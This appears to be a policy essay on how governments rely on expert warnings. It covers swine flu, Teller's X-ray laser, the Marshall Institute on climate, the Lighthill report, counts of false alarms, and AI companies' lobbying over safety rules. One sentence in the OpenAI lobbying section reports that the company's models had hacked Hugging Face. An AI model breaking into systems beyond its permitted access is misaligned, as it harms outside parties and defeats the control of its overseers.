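Ford did try to check the advice. He postponed his decision for two days and asked to hear from the best scientists, and some of those present remember him asking for a full spectrum of views. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, drew up the list with the health officials who wanted the programme. He included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, old enemies who had developed rival polio vaccines, and thought Salk would find any flaw in the plan.

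Salk and Sabin were enemies, so they were unlikely to have agreed on their advice beforehand. But both had spent their careers promoting vaccination, and Sabin had already encouraged the health department in private. Salk told Neustadt and Fineberg that he had seen the programme as a "great opportunity" to protect people against diseases they had no immunity to. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who might have taken different sides.

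On 24 March Ford asked those in the Cabinet Room to raise a hand if they favoured going ahead, and all of them did. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office, but nobody came. Minutes later, with Salk and Sabin beside him, he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

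This procedure was better than the one most politicians follow, but it still failed to bring out the existing dissent. Several of the scientists thought Ford had already decided and that they were there for show. Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Another later regretted not saying that the government should wait until it was sure the threat was real. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked at the advisers' meeting what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody answered, and he was not invited to the White House. As in the vote against the hydrogen bomb, the experts appeared unanimous partly because someone who might have disagreed was absent.

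The disagreement was not hard to find. That evening CBS News reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme was premature but were afraid to say so openly. Its reporters had found them by calling people inside the CDC.

### What the programme cost, and the case for it

Congress approved the money in about three weeks. Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by mid-December. During that time doctors found one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

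They also found Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The CDC had received reports of 107 cases by mid-December, six of them fatal, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency. The disorder affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Ford stopped the programme on 16 December. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

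Sencer and Millar (2006), who ran the programme, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. For once, scientists had found a new strain early enough to make vaccine before the flu season. Waiting for a second outbreak might have let the disease spread faster than people could be protected, since the vaccine takes two weeks to work. They also point out that if swine flu had come, its toll would have been far greater than that of Guillain–Barré.

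The figures partly support them. The fairly mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans. A 2% chance of another like it meant 660 expected deaths, and a 20% chance meant 6,600. At the rates Hansen and Tickner report, vaccinating the whole country would have caused about 1,000 to 2,000 cases of Guillain–Barré, most of them not fatal. So even someone who knew about the side effect might reasonably have supported the programme, provided the vaccine worked well and waiting was impossible.

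The drug companies had to know in March whether to make the vaccine, because they needed fertilised eggs and the roosters would otherwise be slaughtered. But the government could probably have waited to decide whether to inject it. Neustadt and Fineberg fault Sencer for putting both decisions under one deadline. They think he should have named an event that would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months. That claim was easy to make afterwards, but storing the vaccine would at least have let the government choose later whether to use it.

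Sencer lost his job over the affair, so he had a reason to defend it, and one of his recollections is doubtful. He and Millar write that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. But in his memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint, Sencer gave the death toll of 1918–19 as the second numbered fact. He and Millar concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

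### Edward Teller and the X-ray laser

Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, had more to gain from his advice in the 1980s than Sencer had from a pandemic. Teller was promoting a project at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which he had helped to found. Scientists there hoped to explode a nuclear bomb in space and use its energy to fire X-ray beams at Soviet missiles. The X-ray laser became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defense plan, which critics called "Star Wars".

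On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, about a recent nuclear test. He reported "essentially quantitative agreement" between its results and the laboratory's predictions, and considered the laser ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who directed nuclear design at Livermore, disagreed and drafted a correction. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement", a looser match, and to add that many physics questions remained open. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, would know that Teller was a "technical optimist".

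A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, neither of whom was a physicist. He now described a far brighter laser called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as a theory. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Woodruff drafted another correction, saying that it was "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build such a weapon. He estimated that even the older, dimmer design would not reach its goal that century without much more money. Batzel objected to a laboratory employee discussing budgets with Nitze, and this letter was not sent either.

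Teller's letters were full of qualifications. He told McFarlane that the new laser "might be accomplished in principle" within a few years, given moderate support and considerable luck. Batzel cited these words in Teller's defence. But a reader with no training in physics could not judge how much luck the project needed, and was far more likely to remember the description of a desk-sized laser than the qualifications.

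Woodruff resigned his post in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, he said the laboratory had forced him out and moved him to an entry-level position, and in October 1987 the University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a suitable job. A congressman then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to investigate his complaint.

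### What the auditors found

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) was more awkward for Woodruff than most retellings suggest. It compares Teller's statements with what Livermore's managers were telling the same officials and finds most of them similar. Woodruff had written in January 1984 that two of the three measurements Teller mentioned were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". The laboratory's plans also forecast that the original laser would reach its goal in roughly the time Teller gave. Other Livermore scientists who knew the project disagreed among themselves when GAO asked whether Teller's claims were accurate.

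Others at the laboratory therefore shared Teller's optimism. But the comparison cannot show that he was right, because GAO took the managers' statements as its standard without checking them and did not try to decide whose were correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller's statements would still have matched the managers'. Alvin Goldman's worry about experts who share a bias applies to Livermore, which competed for money with other laboratories and other weapons.

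GAO also did not search the laboratory's records for evidence supporting the claim about the desk-sized device. Batzel had already told Congress in February 1986 that no data supported it, though he later added that none refuted it. In April 1985, Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the head of the CIA using test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong.

Representative Pete Stark called the GAO investigation "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded that the agency retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). An earlier inquiry for the Energy Department had also favored Teller, and the officials who received his claims said he had not misled them. However, one of the inquiry's two investigators had been a director of Livermore, and senior officials seldom like to admit that they were misled.

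The United States had not built an X-ray laser that could shoot down a missile when it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. It is uncertain how much Teller's letters changed policy, because Reagan wanted a missile defence anyway. McFarlane never heard from Woodruff, but Nitze listened to Woodruff's objections for about two hours on 7 February 1985. Less than two weeks later, Nitze said in a speech that the United States should deploy defences only if they could survive an attack and cost less than the missiles needed to overcome them.

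Teller's record would have given anyone who checked it a reason to trust him, because he had been right about the hydrogen bomb when eminent colleagues doubted it. The people best placed to correct him worked in the same building, and their superiors discouraged them from putting anything in writing. In July 1988, days after the GAO report, Energy Secretary John Herrington told weapons scientists to keep such disagreements private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Legislators who want an honest account of a technology from inside a laboratory need people like Woodruff to be free to send their letters.

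### Physicists on tobacco and climate

Most American physicists who spoke publicly about the Strategic Defense Initiative doubted that it would work. In 1984 three physicists who supported it founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend it. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, William Nierenberg directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Robert Jastrow had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. The three are the central figures of *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a few prominent physicists used their standing to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, acid rain and global warming.

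Seitz was a solid-state physicist. From 1979 he helped the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds give away about $45 million for medical research. Much of this was respectable work on the causes of disease, and some of the money went to Stanley Prusiner, who later won a Nobel Prize. But Seitz told Vanity Fair in 2006 that the company had not wanted research on the health effects of smoking. In a 1994 paper for the Marshall Institute, he denied that there was good evidence that moderate exposure to secondhand smoke is dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency had concluded a year earlier that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. There is little sign that any president relied on Seitz about tobacco, so this episode mainly shows why a company would want his name.

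The physicists' advice on climate did reach the White House. Nierenberg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1983 report, *Changing Climate*, accepted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but recommended research rather than immediate cuts in emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency had just published a more urgent report. Keyworth, who would receive Teller's first letter two months later, used the Academy's calmer findings to dismiss the agency's report as alarmist.

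In a 1989 Marshall Institute paper, *Global Warming: What Does the Science Tell Us?*, Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg attributed most of the warming so far to the sun and predicted that a less active sun would probably offset the greenhouse effect in the 21st century. Nierenberg presented the argument to White House staff, and John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, used it against proposals to limit emissions. The journal *Science* reported that year that the paper was having a major influence on White House policy.

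The prediction was badly wrong. The year 2024 was about 1°C warmer than 1989, although the sun had grown no brighter. Officials had a better source by 1990. That year, the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which hundreds of specialists had written or reviewed, found that changes in the sun were too small to offset the expected warming.

In 1998 Frederick Seitz wrote a covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, and signed it as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The organisers enclosed an article laid out like one in the Academy's journal, and the Academy publicly dissociated itself from the mailing. Anyone with a science degree could sign the petition, and thousands did, though very few of them had studied the climate. Senator Chuck Hagel cited the signatures as a reason to oppose the treaty, much as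 legislators now cite the signatures on AI statements.

### Replies to Oreskes and Conway

Nierenberg's son Nicolas, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, answered the charges about the 1983 report in a 2010 article for a history journal. They used the committee's papers to argue that its members had approved the summary, and that the summary's caution was normal among scientists at the time. Oreskes and Conway think Nierenberg let the economists on the committee set the tone and put the climate scientists' greater concern in later chapters. Nicolas is not neutral about his father, but other historians can check the documents he cites. Their reply is fairly convincing about 1983, when the evidence was thinner, but it does not justify the 1989 paper.

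In the Marshall Institute's reply, *Clouding the Truth* (2010), William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter objected that Oreskes and Conway had attacked the motives of men who could no longer answer, and had misrepresented Seitz's work for R.J. Reynolds, which had paid for real science. O'Keefe had an interest of his own, as a former senior executive at the American Petroleum Institute. Still, the complaint about motives is partly fair. Oreskes and Conway attribute the physicists' position mostly to hatred of communism and fear that environmental rules would lead to socialism, not to money. People can hold such views sincerely, and whatever the physicists' motives, their argument about the sun has to be answered with evidence.

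The charge of epistemic trespassing fits Seitz well, but Nierenberg and Jastrow were not simply outsiders. Nierenberg ran one of the world's main centres of climate research, and Jastrow's old institute produced some of the best-known climate models. A White House official who looked up their careers would have found good reasons to listen to both men. The official would still have needed to ask whether specialists who had published on the question agreed.

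The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in a 2013 review, thought Oreskes and Conway presented a complicated story in black-and-white terms and gave too much weight to a few individuals. Jastrow did tell an oil industry official in 1991 that scientists generally held the Marshall paper responsible for Bush's opposition to carbon taxes, but he was boasting to a potential ally. Sununu, an engineer by training, had his own doubts about climate models. In May 1989, the White House budget office altered NASA climate scientist James Hansen's Senate testimony to make it sound less certain. Some of Bush's staff probably wanted a reason to do nothing, and eminent physicists gave them a respectable one.

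### James Lighthill on artificial intelligence

AI researchers have also been judged by an outsider. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, whether to keep funding AI. Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He praised factory automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but was far more dismissive of AI research for its own sake, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Many people blame his report for the collapse in AI research that followed, though Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council had steered him in advance. McCarthy, one of the field's founders, noted in his reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject. *Comments on Martin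 Lam's article* defends the choice of Lighthill as normal British practice and calls him an "inside-outsider". Lighthill was right that the methods of his day broke down on large problems, but his opinion of the field's prospects looks too low given what AI does now. The council did better than Ford's staff in one respect, by publishing his survey in 1973 together with comments from four other scientists, including the AI researcher Donald Michie (the full list is in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

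### Whether these cases are typical

Failures like these attract official inquiries and popular books. Few people write a book about sound advice that a government followed, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will think experts mislead governments more often than they do. People can also choose cases to suit their argument, citing swine flu to justify ignoring AI warnings or the Marshall Institute to justify heeding them.

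Counting cases systematically might solve the problem. Hansen and Tickner tried this to find out how often governments that act on early warnings end up regulating something harmless. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment. Most came from a handful of writers who thought governments regulate too much. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international bodies or national agencies or, if there were none, reviews in scientific journals.

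In their study, a case counted as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count. Second, later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
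| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a process that does not seem to matter in people. From 1977, American products containing it had to carry a warning. Regulators held back food irradiation for about twenty years over fears for consumers' health. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a blight to ruin much of the harvest again.

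Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. Their list of alleged false alarms is evidence against the experts who reassure, because it includes acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer, global warming and second-hand smoke, all of which turned out to be real risks.

But the number of false alarms depends heavily on the rules for counting them. A case counted only if there was strong evidence of safety, so the 32 unsettled cases were not included in the total. If all of them proved harmless, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The rule about regulation also excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which was a false alarm by any ordinary definition and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. The fear that altered *E. coli* would start an epidemic is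 missing altogether, although it led to years of official safety rules.

Cox (2007) made a related criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*. He was responding to the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that Hansen and his colleagues called many risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement, or an uncertain statistical link as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their full list so that others could try.

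Hansen and Tickner upheld 4 of the 88 accusations that somebody had overreacted, or about 5%. That figure is not the chance that a warning about AI is false, because the 88 cases are not a sample of warnings. Finding out how often warnings are false would require a list of all warnings, including the many that nobody remembers because nothing happened.

The hazards also differ. Most of the 88 involved chemicals, foods, medicines or radiation, which researchers can test on animals or trace through the health records of people already exposed. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so warnings about it would go under "the jury is still out", perhaps for decades. If governments did not restrict the technology, even a warning that later proved baseless would count only as an unregulated alarm. Under these rules the extinction statement could hardly ever count as a false alarm, even if it was wrong.

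For a fairer test, researchers could list every public warning that prominent scientists gave about their own technology in, say, the fifty years after 1945, along with the reassurances their colleagues gave at the time, and only then look up what happened. No such list appears to exist, and compiling one would require searching old newspapers and hearing records for scientists nobody now remembers.

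## What reliance on warnings risks, and what has been tried against it

Nobody has counted how often warnings like Hinton's turn out to be right, so legislators have to consider each risk of relying on them separately. Critics say that AI warnings help companies write their own rules, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, and will make the public trust scientists less if no catastrophe comes. Voters may also stop listening to an expert once they link that expert with the party they oppose. But a legislator who gives these criticisms too much weight may ignore a real danger because somebody profits from the warning.

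### Regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. He wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

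Economists have long suspected companies of this. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that such rules are most likely to succeed when they also have sincere supporters. His example was the American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because they had no legal competition that day. If Sacks is right, Hinton and Bengio sincerely support AI regulation, as the Baptists did the sales bans, while Amodei stands to gain from it as the bootleggers did.

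Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the attack, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic had just endorsed California's SB 53, which is a better answer to the attack than any of these statements. The law puts its main duties on AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to back a law that exempts nearly all of them.

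Some of Amodei's critics complain that he asks for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that he expected powerful AI within a year or two but wanted governments to start with transparency laws. If he were exaggerating the danger to get harsh rules, he would presumably have asked for harsher ones.

OpenAI has changed its position on state AI regulation several times. In March 2025, with 741 AI bills pending in the states, it asked the White House to override state laws and offer companies a voluntary framework, according to Fortune (2025). That August, in a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to duplicate other governments' safety rules and warned that small companies often could not absorb compliance costs. A year later, after its models had hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make developers monitor models during training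 and tighten their security, which would add to those costs. Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company that could also gain from such rules, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could become a "moat" protecting established companies but might also be necessary.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, security and incident reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (The Next Web, 2026) objects that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on his list, so the rules would place little burden on OpenAI but a heavy one on a smaller rival. Lehane does not claim that OpenAI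 meets every rule he proposes, though he describes monitoring and a safety check that it had recently introduced.

At the same time, the campaign group Leading the Future was fighting state rules on AI. It was financed by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who used his own money rather than the company's. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts this spending with OpenAI's support for state laws. The spending and the support are compatible if the aim is to influence whichever rules prevail.

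| Date | Company | What it asked for | Would it bind the company more tightly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | A voluntary federal framework in place of state laws | No |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | No state rules that duplicate European or federal ones | No |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | A little |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitoring and security duties added to SB 53 | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory federal safety rules | Yes |
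| October 2026 | Anthropic | A federal bill that overrides state laws on the most advanced AI | Partly |

The last row is the most awkward for Anthropic. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

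Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the obstacles the government would face in blocking a model under Anthropic's draft bill. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, though he preferred the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research.

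These faults are almost the opposite of what Sacks alleged. He thought Anthropic wanted rules strict enough to hold back small companies, but this draft would protect Anthropic from the government. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, call it corrosive capture when an industry weakens the rules that apply to it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft restated in legal language what the company had been proposing for months, and left out some things it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for. Cimino also admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

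Hashim suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself because the Trump administration had targeted it. That would be an honest reason to want a judge to review an official's decision to block a model, but it would not explain why the judge should consider the harm on only one side.

In Britain, critics of the industry point to how often ministers meet AI companies, but the number of meetings can't show what anyone conceded. Departments publish lists of these meetings, but each entry gives only a few words about the purpose, and a minister who means to regulate a company also has to meet it. One meeting that does fit the critics' story took place on 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, when Rishi Sunak saw the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His office reported afterwards that they had discussed "existential threats".

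The companies' attempts to shape the law have had mixed results. According to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), Amodei's latest proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Nathan Calvin, who often criticises OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois (Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). Companies sometimes ask for rules that constrain them and sometimes for rules that shield them, so legislators have to judge each draft separately. They can believe what Amodei says about AI agents and still reject his company's test for blocking a model.

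### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. Its editors worried that such talk could draw limited attention away from discrimination and misinformation, which already hurt people. Many researchers who study those harms agree.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would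 matter.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Whichever headlines people read, they thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

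This is good evidence about the public, but the critics were at least as worried about governments. Survey participants can rate both dangers highly, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. The participants also read only a few headlines, once, while legislators hear these warnings for years. Hoes qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. To test the critics' claim about governments, researchers could count hearings, bills and enforcement staff devoted to present harms before and after May 2023, and compare legislatures that heard many extinction warnings with those that heard few.

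Governments' actions since then are mixed evidence. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, on subjects such as deepfakes. The same legislature had addressed both kinds of harm, though it might have done more about one without the other. But in February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That looks like the narrowing the critics feared, but ministers also had reason to please the Trump administration, which disliked work on bias.

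Some people who want more regulation make nearly the reverse complaint. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, who respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction had too little effect to crowd out much concern about other harms. The paper predates Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which showed that a warning of extinction can at least get attention.

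### Trust after a warning fails

Research on trust after failed scientific predictions is thin, and the best of it concerns the weather. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with higher false alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because some residents had stopped taking shelter.

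Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) studied the same effect by asking volunteers to decide each night whether to salt roads against ice. Volunteers who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than slightly reducing the number of false alarms did. This suggests that an expert who tells legislators "I think the chance is about 10%" would help them more than one who only says that disaster is coming.

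Weather warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI, because people hear dozens of them and can see the next morning whether each was right. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) studied grander predictions. They collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that the deadlines of 48 had already passed. They feared that this would damage climate scientists' credibility, but did not measure whether it had.

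In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version nine months later, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous.

More deadlines are approaching, including the year Hinton gave Congress to act and the end of the decade, which Coxon named. If people are still alive in 2031, as most of those who warn about AI expect, someone will quote Coxon as proof that the experts raised a false alarm. Survival would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate of the risk, but listeners who judge a warning by its outcome will usually conclude that it was wrong.

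A warning can also lose credibility because it worked. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the new date, and because little went wrong on 1 January, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If governments restrict superintelligence and no catastrophe follows, a later politician will be able to claim that the danger Hinton warned of was imaginary too.

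### When voters link an expert with one party

In October 2020 *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023) later told a random half of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, and were 38% less likely to seek its information about COVID-19. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell a little. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly changed.

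Surveys suggest that a whole profession can suffer this way. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in October 2023, while Democrats' confidence fell much less. Scientists were highly visible during the pandemic, but there were also school closures and vaccine mandates, and we can't tell from a survey how much each contributed to the drop.

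Concern about AI had not split the parties in this way by late 2026. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same statement, Obernolte is a Republican and Trahan a Democrat, and the gap between Republican and Democratic local officials had halved by 2023. But Hinton's best-known ally in the Senate is Bernie Sanders, and a Republican who already dislikes Sanders's views on billionaires may come to see Hinton as part of the same campaign.

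Company heads are more exposed to distrust because they and their companies fund political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, while Brockman helped to finance the group's opponents. A senator targeted by one group's advertisements has reason to distrust the next warning from that group's donor. Scientists who want both parties to listen could accept invitations from both, stay out of election campaigns, and let people of different politics carry the message. Zhang's results suggest that they would lose little by this restraint.

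### Dismissing a sound warning

From 2000 onwards, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the investor Bernard Madoff was probably running a fraud. The commission's inspector general later found that some staff had discounted him because they saw him as a competitor who wanted a reward. They could have easily settled the question by asking an independent clearing house whether Madoff's trades existed. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, after costing investors billions of dollars.

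A company can also profit from rules against a real danger. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted restrictions for years and then supported an international agreement in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty did suit DuPont, but a legislator who opposed it for that reason would have been dismissing a real threat to the ozone layer.

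*Big bang, low bar* finds a different mistake in *Nature*'s editorial on doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Engineers might accept a 1% yearly chance that a car park floods, but no sensible engineer would accept the same chance that a dam above a city collapses. The dam's collapse is hypothetical too, so calling the risk from AI "hypothetical" is no reason to set it aside.

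The principle's weakness is that anyone can invent a disaster so large that even a minute probability of it seems to justify action. There has to be some reason to think the probability is more than minute. For AI, researchers' median estimate of 5% and the incidents of 2026 are both reasons to look further. A doubtful motive is likewise a reason to ask for evidence that can be checked, such as the equivalent of Madoff's trading records.

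### Technical advice for legislators

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that members would not have to depend on the administration or on industry for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. Its staff consulted experts who disagreed with one another, and usually set out the options without recommending one. The office completed about 750 studies.

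In April 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on the missile defence programme for which Edward Teller was promoting his X-ray laser. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw it, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. The paper gave members of Congress who read it a better guide to the technology than officials got from Teller's letters, but Congress kept funding the programme.

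Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the following year they closed the office, which then cost about $22 million a year. Some complained that its studies arrived too late to affect votes, and some still resented its work on missile defence. Its board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not protect it. Since 2019, a team at GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, has done similar work.

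Britain's Parliament has had an Office of Science and Technology since 1989, best known for four-page briefings that outside experts check before publication. A busy member can read one before a debate, which was seldom true of the American office's book-length studies. But any short briefing on AI will soon be out of date, as the House of Lords Library's was within seven months.

The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same idea across countries. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 96 experts contributed to the January 2025 edition, which Bengio chaired. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and his colleagues recommended no policies. On loss of control, they recorded that some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.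 A legislator who quotes that passage tells colleagues far more about expert opinion than one who quotes Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%.

The panel has also published shorter updates since October 2025, because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with the technology. It has had less success getting politicians to use its work. Von der Leyen, for example, ignored it in May 2025. A senator who distrusts Bengio may also distrust a report he chaired, even if it describes his opponents fairly. Adding a co-chair known for doubting the danger would make the report harder to dismiss.

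### From an expert report to a law

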